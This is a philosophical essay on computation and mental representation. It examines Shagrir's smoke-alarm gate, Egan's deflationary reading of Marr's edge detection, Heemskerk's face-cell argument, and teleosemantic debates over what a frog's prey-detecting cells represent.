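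This is a good objection to anyone who looks no further than the siren. Fresco proposes looking further, with what he calls a *long-arm* strategy, on which even things in the environment may count as a computation's inputs and outputs. He imagines a brain circuit that hopping mice and golden hamsters share. It receives one signal for hunger and another for the sight of food, and its output sends the animal foraging. Given how each species lives, the mouse may do better to forage only when it is hungry and sees food, and the hamster when either is true. The circuit would then have the function of computing AND in the mouse and OR in the hamster. Fresco admits that he designed the example to make this point. He also calls his answer to the three-level case, which involves a tree-climbing monkey, only partial.

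On the long-arm strategy, we determine what the siren's gate computes by looking at how the people in the warehouse respond. If they leave the building at any sound, soft and loud have the same effect and the gate computes OR. If they ignore the soft sound, it computes AND. If they respond to silence, soft and loud in three different ways, such as carrying on, checking for fire and running, neither reading explains what happens. Appealing to content wouldn't support either reading, because the siren would plausibly have three messages as well.

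Shagrir also replies with an example of a gate whose content doesn't match its function. Its middle and high outputs both encode oranges, but only a high output moves an arm. He says that the OR structure explains how the device sorts apples from oranges, and he does not deny that the AND structure might explain the movement. The example is similar to the alarm, but with sorting instead of ringing. It shows that the arm's movement alone can't determine everything the gate computes, though a defender of Piccinini could ask what makes the middle output encode oranges. If another part of the device responds to middle and high outputs as one signal, or if the device was designed to use them that way, a broader account of function could include that too. Shagrir answers that an account of function that always matched content would explain what content is, not show that computation doesn't need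 it. The two sides would then disagree less about the gate than about whether such facts of use should be called content.

### Describing the gate below AND and OR

Dewhurst instead denies that the gate's computation is either AND or OR. He identifies a computation by the physical transformations the device carries out. On his view, the first three columns of the table fully specify what the gate computes, and the last two add a logical interpretation. He accepts that the gate's logical function is indeterminate until somebody identifies what its states represent, but denies that this makes its computation indeterminate.

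If he is right, Ramsey's argument for interior representations is weaker, because a theory could break a task down into computations without positing any representations. Claiming that the signals between the parts have content would require a further reason.

There is also a positive motive for separating computation from representation, which is that computation might help to explain representation. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, points out that philosophers have neglected this possibility and have mostly used representation to explain computation, following Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". His approach reverses the order, and it can succeed only if we can say what a system computes before we say what it represents, since otherwise the explanation is circular. Shagrir accepts this condition on any theory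 that uses computation to explain content, but he doubts that anyone has yet given a satisfactory naturalistic theory of content.

Dewhurst's purely physical description faces a serious problem, because no two gates are physically identical. He concedes that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems ever perform the same computation. He suggests relying on experts to say which physical differences are relevant, and grants that some arbitrariness relative to the observer will remain, as he thinks it does in any science.

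Coelho Mollo's remedy, as both Shagrir and Fresco describe it, is to identify a computation by its *functional profile*, meaning the number of classes of input and output that the device distinguishes and how it maps inputs to outputs. Relabelling high, middle and low as A, B and C would not change the computation, and a hydraulic gate with the same pattern would perform the same one. A two-level AND gate would perform a different computation, which Coelho Mollo accepts because a three-level gate can do more. Shagrir objects that engineers who built a batch of sensors to work by AND would call them computationally equivalent even if some turned out to have a third level.

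In the alarm, the answer depends on what we are explaining. If we replaced Shagrir's gate with an ordinary OR gate that produced 8 volts whenever either detector found any smoke, the bell would ring as before, so Shagrir would call the two gates equivalent for the bell system. But the sprinklers would also turn on at the first trace of smoke. Anyone explaining the whole alarm needs all three voltage levels, because the gate has to be able to ring the bell without opening the valve.

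So the profile Coelho Mollo favours suits one frame, the whole alarm, better than it suits either half. The profile may also depend on the frame. By his definition, as Fresco quotes it, values belong to the same class if they lead to uniform behaviour of "the whole device". Middle and high therefore belong to different classes if the device is the gate, but to the same class if it is the gate together with the bell.

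### What depends on the system

The gate still has its three levels when nothing is connected to its output, and its physics still allows two ways of grouping them and rules out the third. None of this depends on a frame. But nothing about the isolated gate makes AND a better description than OR. The publisher's summary of Copeland and Shagrir (2026), *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describes this kind of indeterminacy, in which a fixed physical system could be computing any of several functions and no fact determines which.

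Connecting the bell supplies such a fact. An engineer who cares only about sprinklers may ignore the bell, but ignoring it doesn't make it ring only when both detectors sense heavy smoke. Shagrir likewise says that what a system computes is relative to a task but not to an observer. The case therefore supports the system-relative reading.

*The (In)Determinacy of Computation* (Curtis-Trudel, 2022) comes closer to the interest-dependent reading. Curtis-Trudel worries that computational explanation seems to need a single description of a system, when many fit. He answers that what a system computes is determinate relative to a labelling scheme, a way of regarding the system that the context specifies. This seems right for the unconnected gate, and we can choose the scheme. When the gate is inside the alarm, we can still label 5 volts as we like, but a scheme that gives 5 volts and 1 volt the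 same label will fail to explain why the bell rings. Interests would matter more only in something like the siren case, if no fact about the warehouse settled whether a soft sound counted as a warning and somebody had to decide.

The bell and the sprinklers differ in whether 5 volts and 8 volts count as one vehicle or two, and in what those voltages indicate about the smoke. If the signal counts as a representation at all, it counts as one in both systems. Fresco and colleagues suggest that a single neuronal structure might likewise serve several cognitive functions, each through a different computation. Such a structure would have different contents for different parts of the brain, but it could still represent something for each of them.

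## Edge detection in Marr's theory of vision

David Marr wanted to explain how people and animals get from the light on their retinas to knowing what is where around them. In the early stages of his theory, which he published with Ellen Hildreth in 1980, the visual system detects sharp changes in brightness across an image, because these often mark the boundaries of objects. Marr described some of the inner states in this process as representing edges. Philosophers still disagree about whether that description explains anything.

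### From brightness to edges

The process starts with a grid of numbers that records how bright the image is at each point. Here is one row of the grid, crossing from a dark surface to a light one:

10 10 10 20 20 20

Subtracting each value from the next gives 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Doing the same with these differences gives the second differences:

0 10 −10 0

The sign changes from plus to minus between the third and fourth points of the row, where the brightness jumps. Marr and Hildreth called such a sign change a *zero-crossing*, and it marks a candidate edge.

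Real images are noisy, and noise produces zero-crossings too. If the brightness alternates between 10 and 12 from point to point, the second differences alternate between −4 and 4, so every gap between neighbouring points looks like an edge. The remedy is to blur the image first. Suppose we replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The alternating values all become 11, and their zero-crossings disappear. The step becomes 10, 10, 12.5, 17.5, 20, 20, with second differences of 2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5, so its zero-crossing stays where it was.

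In two dimensions, let I be the image and G a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights for the blurring. The symbol ∗ means that we apply the weights at every point of the image, and ∇², the Laplacian, adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Then

∇²(G ∗ I) = (∇²G) ∗ I.

The left side blurs the image and then differentiates it twice. The right side gets the same result with a single filter, ∇²G. In our row, this filter adds a quarter of each value two places to the left and right and subtracts half of the middle value. At the third point this gives 2.5 − 5 + 5 = 2.5, as before.

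A zero-crossing shows only that the brightness changes. As Egan explains, the cause may be a change in depth, in the orientation of a surface, in the lighting or in how much light a surface reflects. In Marr's theory, the visual system therefore compares the outputs of filters with different amounts of blur. When sharp changes appear in the same place in the outputs of several filters, they probably have a physical cause, and the system builds a structure that Marr labelled EDGE. Later stages use these structures to work out the depth and orientation of surfaces.

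Each stage's output is the next stage's input, so what a theory has to explain, and what it can use in the explanation, depends on the system we choose. A theory of the filter has to explain how 10 10 10 20 20 20 becomes 0 10 −10 0. A theory of edge detection has to explain how a grid of brightness values becomes a set of edges, and the filter's output is an interior representation. In a theory of how an animal sees what is where, the edges are interior as well.

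The standard of correctness also depends on which system is being explained. Suppose a shadow covers half of a white table and produces our row of numbers. The filter's calculation is correct, and the zero-crossing is in the right place, since the image does get brighter there. But if a later stage treats the zero-crossing as the edge of the table, the animal has misjudged the scene.

### Edges as a gloss

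Egan's account of this theory is *deflationary*, in that it gives the content of inner states a much smaller role than most philosophers do. She separates the *theory proper*, which is all we need for the explanation, from an *intentional gloss*, an informal description of inner states as being about things in the world. The theory proper of edge detection contains the function ∇²G, the steps that compute it, and the inner structures involved. It also contains an ecological component, which is Egan's term in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* for facts about the surroundings, such as that sharp changes in brightness tend to occur at object boundaries. These facts explain why an animal that computes this function can find its way around. The statement that a structure represents an edge belongs to the gloss.

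On her account, the gloss is still useful because it connects the mathematics with the ability the scientist wanted to explain, which people normally describe in terms of seeing things correctly or incorrectly. It also helps readers follow what is happening inside the system, and early in an investigation it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

Egan supports the distinction by imagining the same filter in another sensory system. In hearing, it would still compute ∇²G, and she thinks it plausible that every sense has such a filter. If our six numbers were the loudness of a sound at successive moments, the zero-crossing would mark when the sound suddenly got louder. The filter's mathematical content would be the same, but its cognitive content would concern sounds instead of surfaces.

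Another of her examples is a visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism has states that vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there see their surroundings. A publisher wants one textbook that will sell on both planets, so the theorist writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix to learn how people see edges. The theory proper is the same in both editions, and the better content is the one that suits the readers.

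Moving the filter from vision to hearing changes what the rest of the animal uses it for, whether or not any scientist is interested, so this example makes content system-relative. Only the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" suggests that content is interest-dependent, because nothing about Visua or its surroundings changes between the two editions. Egan finds the same latitude in Marr's theory, where a theorist who thinks the causes of a zero-crossing are too varied may say that it represents a discontinuity in the image.

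### Does content have to be essential?

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan summarises her 2025 book in three claims. Calling a state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state might have had a different content or none. And people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

Ramsey defended the opposite view in *Defending Representation Realism* (2020). According to Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), Ramsey takes realism to include the claim that content does not simply come from our own interpretations. He also argues that a change in a state's content is no reason to deny that it had content before. This seems to be the right answer to the hearing example. A man whose sister has a child is an uncle, even though he would be the same man if she had none.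 Similarly, the outputs of a filter in an eye may concern surfaces even though those of an identical filter in an ear would not.

Orlandi (2026) gives a similar answer in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, depending on where we put it and what it measures there. Orlandi adds that Egan begs the question when she assumes that the visual filter and its auditory twin are in states of the same kind, because their states differ in kind if we sort states partly by what they are for.

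Egan's other argument is harder to answer. She thinks no natural relation picks out one content for the state, so the theorist's purposes have to do it. Orlandi, who says Ramsey also finds this argument unpersuasive, replies that our inability to say exactly what a state represents does not show that it represents nothing. The mechanism and its surroundings also rule out many attributions. Egan accepts this, saying we could interpret a system as representing share prices only if its states tracked the market. But Orlandi's reply does not settle how to choose between contents that fit equally well, such as "edge" and "edgedow", and the explainer's purpose may be the only basis for that choice.

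### The face-cell test

In his doctoral thesis, *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) tries to answer Egan without relaxing her standards. He accepts that content belongs to the theory proper only if scientists use it to tell inner states apart and some natural relation determines it. He also accepts her demand that a change in content make a difference to the system itself, which he takes to mean a difference in either what the system can do or how it does it. He argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets these conditions.

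Chang and Tsao showed the monkeys computer-generated faces, each defined by 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, a later modelling study that built its faces in a similar way, explains that the shape numbers summarise the positions of landmarks on the face. The appearance numbers summarise what varies between images once a computer has warped every face so that its landmarks are in the average positions.

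The researchers recorded how strongly individual cells responded in regions of the brain that specialise in faces. For each cell they then averaged the numbers of all the faces shown, giving more weight to faces that made the cell fire more. The result is the cell's preferred direction, or *axis*, in the 50-dimensional space of faces. They found that a cell's response depends on how far a face lies along this axis. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the rule as

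r = c · f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f lists the features of the face, c lists the weight that the cell gives to each feature, and c₀ is a constant.

As a simplified example with two features, suppose a face scores 2 for eye spacing and −1 for skin tone, and c₀ is 20 for both recorded cells. The first cell, with weights of 5 and 0, responds with 20 + 10 + 0 = 30. The second, with weights of 0 and 5, responds with 20 + 0 − 5 = 15. Changing the skin tone changes only the second cell's response.

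Cells in the middle face regions responded mainly to shape, and those in a region further forward mainly to appearance. (Heemskerk reverses these in his summary, as a sentence he quotes from the study shows, but his argument doesn't depend on which region responds to which.) Chang and Tsao used the responses of about 200 cells to reconstruct, with high accuracy, the faces the monkeys had seen.

Other scientists have qualified these results. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, deny that the study "cracked the code" of how primates recognise individual faces. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that a cell's axis for faces at first matches its axis for other objects, then switches about a tenth of a second after the image appears. A cell may therefore not have one fixed axis.

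Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function. Each multiplies features by weights and adds up the results, so they do not differ mathematically. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by content, since one kind encodes shape and the other appearance.

Heemskerk anticipates the obvious reply that the weights are part of the function, so 5x + 0y and 0x + 5y are different functions. He answers that no mathematical principle explains why the weights are what they are. To explain that, and so to explain face recognition, we have to say which features of a face the numbers measure. But Egan can say this without mentioning content, because her ecological component may include the fact that a cell's firing varies with the shape of a face.

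Heemskerk has a better argument against relying on such correlations. A state correlates with many things, and the rest of the brain can use only some of those correlations. He imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, connected to cells that respond to any rate above 50 as they do to 50. An experimenter with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the brain could not. Similarly, the bell in the smoke alarm responded the same way to 5 volts as to 8. A state can represent for a system only what the rest of the system can extract from it, and this limit does not depend on the experimenter's purposes.

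In the face study, Chang and Tsao showed what researchers could read from the cells. They hypothesized that later brain areas read the cells in the same simple way, but Heemskerk acknowledges that this still needs further testing.

He also imagines that all faces lost their shapes and that sounds from space began to set off the shape cells. If the sounds had nothing to do with faces, the cells would misrepresent them as shapes, because the rest of the brain would go on using the cells to recognise faces. But suppose each face came with its own sound, one for each of the old shapes. If these sounds affected the cells exactly as the shapes used to, people could recognise faces as before. The cells might now represent sounds instead of shapes, although nothing inside the head had changed.

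Heemskerk concedes that a change of content would then make no difference to the system. He points out that Egan's mathematical functions have the same weakness, since we could swap one function for another with the same structure without changing anything inside the system. We found this with the multiplier, whose running total we could recode without changing the wiring. The comparison shows that mathematical content is no more secure than content about faces, but not that the system alone fixes either kind. Heemskerk therefore narrows the range of acceptable contents without reducing it to one.

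### Are the vehicles any safer?

Egan is a realist about vehicles. She compares them to genes, which biologists pick out by what they do while ignoring much of their chemistry. The structure called EDGE has its causes and effects however anyone describes it. Two criticisms are meant to show that she cannot be a realist about vehicles while treating their content as a gloss.

Shagrir agrees with Egan that computational theories do not refer to things like edges. But he also argued, with his gate example, that content determines which function a system computes. If that is right and content is a gloss, then the function is partly a gloss too. That would undermine Egan's claim that computational structures are as real as written texts and maps.

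The visual filter has a mild version of this problem. If we reverse the sign of every output, our row becomes 0 −10 10 0, and the zero-crossing stays in the same place. We could therefore say that the filter computes −∇²G, if we interpret the later stages to match. Both descriptions put the edge at the step, so content about edges does not determine which formula the filter computes. Egan can reply that the two formulas describe the same causal organisation, and that this organisation is what she takes to be real. For the gate, a defender of her view could point to causal facts about the devices connected to it.

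Egan has more trouble with a criticism from neuroscience. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that vehicles are hard to find in a brain. Researchers look for activity that varies with something in the experiment, such as a feature of the stimulus, and provisionally treat that thing as the content. They may later revise both the vehicle and the content, for example by deciding that the timing of a cell's signals matters instead of their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells instead of one. Since content guides the search throughout, Mace and Roskies think it is arbitrary to leave it out of the theory. They expect Egan's position to collapse into either realism about both vehicles and content or the view that both depend on our purposes.

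Egan had already granted that content guides discovery. A prospector may find gold by following a legend about a buried city, but the legend does not explain why the gold is there. If content plays only this role in neuroscience, her account of vehicles stands. Mace and Roskies raise a stronger worry, that the brain may not determine a single correct way to divide its activity into vehicles. If several divisions explained an animal's behaviour equally well, the choice between them would depend on the scientist's purpose. This would be the siren problem again, with neurons in place of voltages. Whether brains are like this is an empirical question. The problem does not arise at the level of the filter in Marr's theory, because the theory specifies which states the next stage responds to.

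### What depends on the purpose

Even if the vehicle is real and its content is partly chosen, Egan appears to think that the content decides whether it is a representation. She says that structures function as representations "just in case" an interpretation assigns them contents, and that without one they would be mere causal relays. But on her view every interpretation, including the mathematical one, has a practical rationale. EDGE's status as a representation therefore seems to be interest-dependent in the strongest sense. It would have its causal role whatever we thought, but it would be a representation only because somebody found it useful to treat it as one.

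This answer does not meet Ramsey's job description challenge. Assigning a content to EDGE does not change what EDGE does, so it cannot turn a relay into something with a representational job. Egan recognizes this difficulty but rejects the challenge. She thinks a successful explanation of representation will always seem to leave representation out, just as biochemistry seems to leave out the vital force people once believed in.

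Her "just in case" also has a limited scope. She asks when a scientific theory of some ability is committed to representations, not what representations are in general, and answers that the theory must identify vehicles and assign them contents. Whether a theory posits representations can depend on its author's purposes, but it doesn't follow that the states themselves are representations only because of those purposes. An engineer who describes the supermarket till purely in volts posits no representations, but the signal on the wire may still represent the weight of the apples for the circuit that multiplies it.

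In Marr's theory, EDGE has a role of this kind. Later stages use it to locate surfaces, and an animal that acts on the result can go wrong. A walker who takes a shadow for a kerb lifts her foot unnecessarily, regardless of what vision scientists want to know. Egan holds that a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss, but she also says that the ability being explained supplies the standard of success. Once we choose which ability to explain, the walker's misstep counts as a failure without any further decision from us.

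The explainer therefore has less choice about the gloss than Egan's wording suggests. A theorist may say that EDGE represents a boundary, an edgedow or a discontinuity in the image, because the state's use and surroundings allow all three, but not that it represents share prices. Within those limits the content is interest-dependent, but the state's status as a representation is system-relative, because it depends on what the later stages do with the state. If we took the filter out of the eye and fed it brightness values on a bench, it would still compute ∇²G, but its zero-crossings would no longer contribute to vision.

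## The frog's prey-detecting cells and the firing pin of a gun

In Marr's theory, many stages of processing come between an edge signal and the animal's behavior. A frog seems to need far fewer to catch a fly. Some cells in its eye fire when something small and dark moves nearby, and the frog snaps. Neuroscientists often say that such cells represent prey because they respond to it reliably. Ramsey uses the term *receptors* for inner states that are called representations for this reason. He thinks that responding reliably is not enough to make something a representation, and he compares these cells with the firing pin of a gun.

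### What makes the cells fire

A frog surrounded by food will starve if none of it moves, but it will leap at a bit of dangled meat. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts (1959) studied what the eye contributes to this behaviour. Earlier physiologists had tested the frog's eye with small spots of light and found cells that respond when a light comes on, when it goes off, or both. Lettvin and his co-authors suspected that spots were the wrong test because the eye might detect patterns, so they used things a frog would eat, things it would flee from, and various geometrical shapes.

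The researchers placed a fine electrode in the frog's optic nerve, or in the *tectum*, the part of the brain where the nerve ends. They put an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across in front of the eye and used a magnet on the outside to move objects around its inner surface. They found four main types of nerve fibre. One type responds to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another to moving edges only, and another to dimming. The fourth type, which they called *convexity detectors* and thought the most remarkable, responds to small, dark objects with a curved boundary.

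A convexity detector fires when an object about 3° wide or smaller crosses its part of the visual field. (A thumb at arm's length spans about 2°.) The detector does not respond to a long straight edge. When the researchers moved in a dark square 8° wide, it stayed silent if a side led but fired well if a corner led. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The researchers said they were tempted to call these detectors "bug perceivers".

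The experiment showed what makes the fibres fire, but not what their firing does. The frogs lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which frogs keep still, so none snapped at anything. Lettvin and colleagues named what each fibre measures after the quality that excited it most, which is how receptors are labelled, only by what activates them.

The 1959 recordings came from fibres that run from the frog's eye to its tectum, not from the visual cortex, where *Representation Re-construed* and some other philosophical discussions place the fly-detecting cells. Physiologists later concluded that no type of cell in the retina of frogs or toads responds specifically to prey. They found more selective cells in the brain, especially in the toad's tectum.

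Researchers moved a dark bar, 20 millimetres long and 2.5 wide, past a toad. The toad turned to catch the bar when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but ignored it when it moved crosswise. A type of tectal cell known as T5.2 also fired more strongly at the lengthwise bar, and in a freely moving toad a burst of firing from one of these cells came just before the turn. After the researchers damaged the pretectum, a neighbouring area that normally inhibits the tectum, the cells fired strongly at the crosswise bar as well, and the toad turned towards it. T5.2 cells respond only very weakly in a toad that has eaten its fill. The "bug detector" of the philosophical literature therefore simplifies a system that includes several types of cell in the eye and the brain.

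### Why a firing pin is a problem

Smoke reliably indicates fire, but it is not a representation in the sense that matters to cognitive science. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1988 that a representation must also have the function of indicating something. As Sprevak summarises his account, a state X represents Y if X depends on Y in a lawlike way and the system came to include X because of that dependence. Smoke fails the second condition, since no system came to include it because it indicates fire. The frog's cells seem to meet both conditions. Frogs whose cells responded to insects caught more insects, so natural selection preserved the wiring. The account also allows for error, because a cell whose function is to indicate insects may fire at a lead pellet.

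Ramsey replies that a firing pin also satisfies both conditions. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin strikes the cartridge and the gun goes off. The pin's movement depends reliably on the trigger, and gunmakers include a pin for that reason. But nobody says the pin represents the trigger being pulled. Sprevak mentions a similar example, the spark plug that links a car's accelerator pedal to its drive shaft.

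Ramsey thinks that the dependence is enough to explain these cases. Once we know that the pin moves when the trigger does, we can explain how the gun works and why it has a pin. Adding that the pin represents the trigger explains nothing further. He thinks the same is true of the frog. The cell fires when an insect passes, the firing helps to start the snap, and evolution kept the arrangement because it helped frogs catch food.

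Ramsey also rejects a principle behind Dretske's account, that if a system includes a part because it carries information, then carrying information is that part's function. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, reports Ramsey's example of planting a tree in his backyard for shade. The length of the tree's shadow depends on the position of the sun, and Ramsey planted the tree because of this dependence. But he uses the shadow to keep cool, so it represents nothing. If he put stones on the lawn and read the time from the shadow, it would become a representation without any change in the tree. In this example, whether the shadow is a representation depends on how Ramsey uses it, though not on what a scientist wants to explain.

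In the comments on *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Eric Thomson defends Dretske by separating the question of why an animal moves now from the question of how its inner states came to be connected to its muscles. He suspects that information helps to answer only the second. An animal that learns from rewards would not have connected a state to a particular movement if the state had carried different information. This may be right about learning, but it doesn't exclude the firing pin, because a gunmaker would also have left out the pin if it had moved at the wrong times.

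Sprevak offers a more promising defence. He accepts that a state is not a representation just because it responds reliably to something, even if responding is its function, but it may be one because of its wider role. Ramsey accepts that the parts of an inner model are representations, because they stand in for things when the system works out what to do. Sprevak sees no reason why a receptor could not be part of such a model.

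The frog's tectum gives this suggestion some support. The four types of fibre end in four layers, each laid out as a continuous map of the retina, and the maps line up with one another. Which endings are active therefore depends on where the insect is, and the frog has to aim at the insect. But a map-like layout is not enough to make something a representation, since a piano's hammers are in the same order as its keys and do not represent them. Whether the frog's layout represents anything depends on whether the frog uses it for more than passing signals along.

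A toad that sees prey behind a fence will walk around the fence to reach it. On one hypothesis, cells that respond to barriers inhibit the prey cells in the matching part of the map, leaving the cells just beside that part to direct the toad past the end of the fence. If this is correct, the toad's brain combines information about two objects according to where they are. This internal process is much closer to using a map than anything a firing pin does.

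### The restriction to organisms

*Representation Re-construed* takes a different approach. It agrees that firing pins represent nothing, but points out that cognitive scientists never said they did. The scientists must therefore be applying some unstated restriction. The paper proposes that a state *s* represents a state of affairs *p* if

1. *p* regularly and reliably causes *s*, and
2. *s* is a functional state of a mechanism that produces behaviour in an organism.

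An "organism" in this sense need not be alive. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, counts as one. Something qualifies if someone attributes goals to it and believes that its internal mechanisms produce behaviour that serves those goals. Most people readily see frogs this way, but not guns.

The goals we attribute to an organism also help determine the content of its representations. We say that the frog's cells represent insects because frogs need to eat and insects are food. On a crude receptor theory, the cells would represent "insect or pellet", since they can't distinguish the two. According to the paper, talk of representation is useful because it picks out the descriptions of a mechanism that matter to the organism's goals. Cells in the visual cortex use glucose and respond to edges, but only the response to edges matters to how the animal finds its way around.

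We can test the restriction by treating the gun as part of a larger system. If the gun is mounted on a sentry robot that patrols a gate and shoots at intruders, people would readily attribute goals and behaviour to the robot. The gun's firing pin is now part of a mechanism that produces the robot's behaviour, and intruders reliably cause the pin to move. By the paper's two conditions, the pin now represents intruders, even though the pin and what it does have not changed.

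A similar problem arises inside the frog. The muscles that launch its tongue contract when an insect passes, and they are part of a mechanism that produces behaviour, so on the paper's account they would represent the insect. The paper acknowledges that its account is liberal and covers states that both indicate something and trigger a response. But calling a contracted tongue muscle a representation of a fly seems hardly better than calling a firing pin a representation. The account excludes the gun because people don't see guns as organisms, not because it distinguishes representations from relays.

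*Representation Re-construed* claims that scientists *ascribe* representations relative to a construal, not that representations *exist* relative to one. It therefore rejects the worry that the status of representations depends on people's interests. Similarly, being able to see an ambiguous drawing as a duck doesn't make ducks any less real.

This is a fair defence, but it leaves open what makes the frog's cells representations, if they are. If we used the account to explain this, the cells' status as representations would depend on our willingness to see frogs as having goals. The obvious way to avoid this is to replace the goals we attribute with needs the frog has regardless of what anyone thinks, such as the need to catch food to survive.

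### What the cells are about

Teleological theories of content start from facts like these and hold that what a representation stands for depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* explores an approach on which even nonconscious states can represent in the fullest sense, so we do not have to decide whether frogs are conscious.

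According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, most such theories define a trait's function as the effect that explains why natural selection favoured traits of that type. Animals have salivary glands, for example, because saliva is useful, so the glands' function is to secrete it. The function of the frog's cells is harder to identify because their useful effects form a chain. The cells respond to small, dark, moving things, which helps trigger a snap, which puts food in the frog's stomach. Every link helps explain why the cells were selected, so we still need to know which one determines what they represent.

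Karen Neander chose the first link. A part of an animal may have several functions, but she held that it malfunctions only when it fails at its most specific one. A heart pumps blood and so supplies the brain with oxygen. If the lungs collapse, the brain gets too little oxygen, but the heart is not malfunctioning. Likewise, the eyes of a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet are not malfunctioning. Its prey-detecting cells are responding to a small, dark, moving thing, as they should, so on her view that is what they represent.

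In Neander's 2017 version of the theory, as Collier states it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a non-conceptual state, such as a simple perception that requires no concepts, represents F exactly when its function is to be set off by F. This favours a fly's appearance over its food value as what the frog's cells represent, because the fly's nutrients do not make the cells fire. For the toad's T5.2 cells, Neander proposed the content "small, elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis".

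Ruth Millikan argues that the frog's cells represent food. She starts with the *consumer* of a signal, meaning the system that uses it. In the frog, the consumer includes the mechanisms that aim and launch the tongue, and their function is to get food into the stomach. When the frog's ancestors snapped successfully, they succeeded because food was there. The food's size and color mattered only because small, dark, moving things in a pond are usually edible. For Millikan, a signal represents the condition its consumer needs to succeed in the normal way, which in the frog's case is the presence of food.

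The two theories disagree about when the frog is mistaken:

| What makes the cells fire | If they represent small, dark, moving things | If they represent frog food |
|---|---|---|
| A passing fly | Correct | Correct |
| A moving lead pellet | Correct | Mistaken |
| A large pale stone, because the cells are damaged | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| A motionless pale grub, because the cells are damaged | Mistaken | Correct |

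*How Frogs See the World* proposes to settle such disputes by asking which content fits the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. It argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because the content the theory assigns includes being frog food and leaves out being small, dark and moving. The toad experiments make this plausible. To predict whether a toad would turn towards a bar, researchers needed to know the bar's shape and direction of movement, but it made no difference that the bar was inedible.

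A defender of Millikan could answer that this explains why the toad turns, but not why turning keeps toads alive, which we can't explain without mentioning food. The defender would find it harder to say which of the consumer's needs belong in the content. The tongue's success also requires that the food be within reach, light enough to swallow and not poisonous. If the content is whatever condition the consumer needs, it is unclear why it should be just "food" rather than food that meets all these conditions.

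Neander has the opposite problem. She has to explain why the content includes the object and not just its image on the retina. A fly casts a small, dark, moving image there, and the cells respond to that image as well as to the fly. She answers that they respond to the image as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. But this rule may include too much. The fly moves because its muscles contract, so we could also say that the cells respond to the movement as a means of responding to the muscles, and Neander wanted perceptions to represent visible surfaces rather than muscles.

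It may also be hard to say which part's function we should look at. Lettvin and colleagues found that the brain sends signals back to the retina, and thought that these signals affect the sensitivity of the retina's cells. In toads, the pretectum helps make the T5.2 cells selective. Learning matters too. After experimenters repeatedly fed toads by hand, the toads came to treat large moving objects, such as the hand, as prey. Nicholas Shea's account of task functions allows for functions that come from learning.

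Jerry Fodor's objection threatens both theories. He argued that in a pond without pellets, a frog would snap at the same times whether its cells meant "food" or "food or pellet", so natural selection could not favour one content over the other. The usual answer is that only some properties of the frog's prey made a difference. Being dark and moving made the cells fire, and being nutritious made the snap worthwhile. Pellets had no part in either. This answer excludes the pellets, but it gives no reason to prefer Neander's content to Millikan's or the reverse.

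The disagreement is partly about where to draw the system's boundary. Neander can determine the content by studying the detector, whose firing is an exterior output. Adding the tongue to the system makes the firing interior but doesn't change its content. Millikan has to include the consumer from the start, so the firing is already interior to the system that gives it content. If another species used the same detector to dodge biting flies, Neander would give its cells the same content as the frog's, while Millikan would say they represent something like danger.

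On both theories, content comes from a history of selection. A scientist's interests may lead her to mention one content rather than the other, but they don't give the cells either one.

Neither theory solves the problem of the firing pin, however. The pin has the function of being moved by the trigger, so Neander's formula would give it the content "someone has pulled the trigger" if the pin were a representation. The formula doesn't determine whether the pin is a representation, because it addresses Ramsey's content question and not his job question. In his comments on *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Ramsey says that teleological theories have confused the two questions.

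### Who receives the signal

Millikan's notion of a consumer at least suggests how to distinguish the frog from the gun. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (2016) makes the point with a neon sign that advertises a drink. The sign may represent the drink in one sense, but it functions as a representation only if it provides input to somebody in the street. For the frog's cells, we have to ask who or what receives input from them.

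Rosa Cao asked this question about the brain in *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012). She argued that a signal carries meaning only if its receiver is *competent*, meaning that it can use such signals to obtain rewards from its environment, and has some flexibility in how it responds to them. A cartridge meets neither requirement, because it gains nothing from exploding and goes off every time the firing pin strikes it. These requirements therefore exclude the gun regardless of how anyone construes it.

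A frog's optic nerve fibre ends in the tectum, where it affects tectal cells. A tectal cell seems a poor candidate for the signal's receiver, even though it is the next neuron, because it does not catch flies itself and blood nourishes it whether or not the latest signal came from an insect. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, adds that most neurons do not divide, so they leave no descendants for natural selection to work on. They therefore have no evolutionary interests of their own, or only in a very stretched sense.

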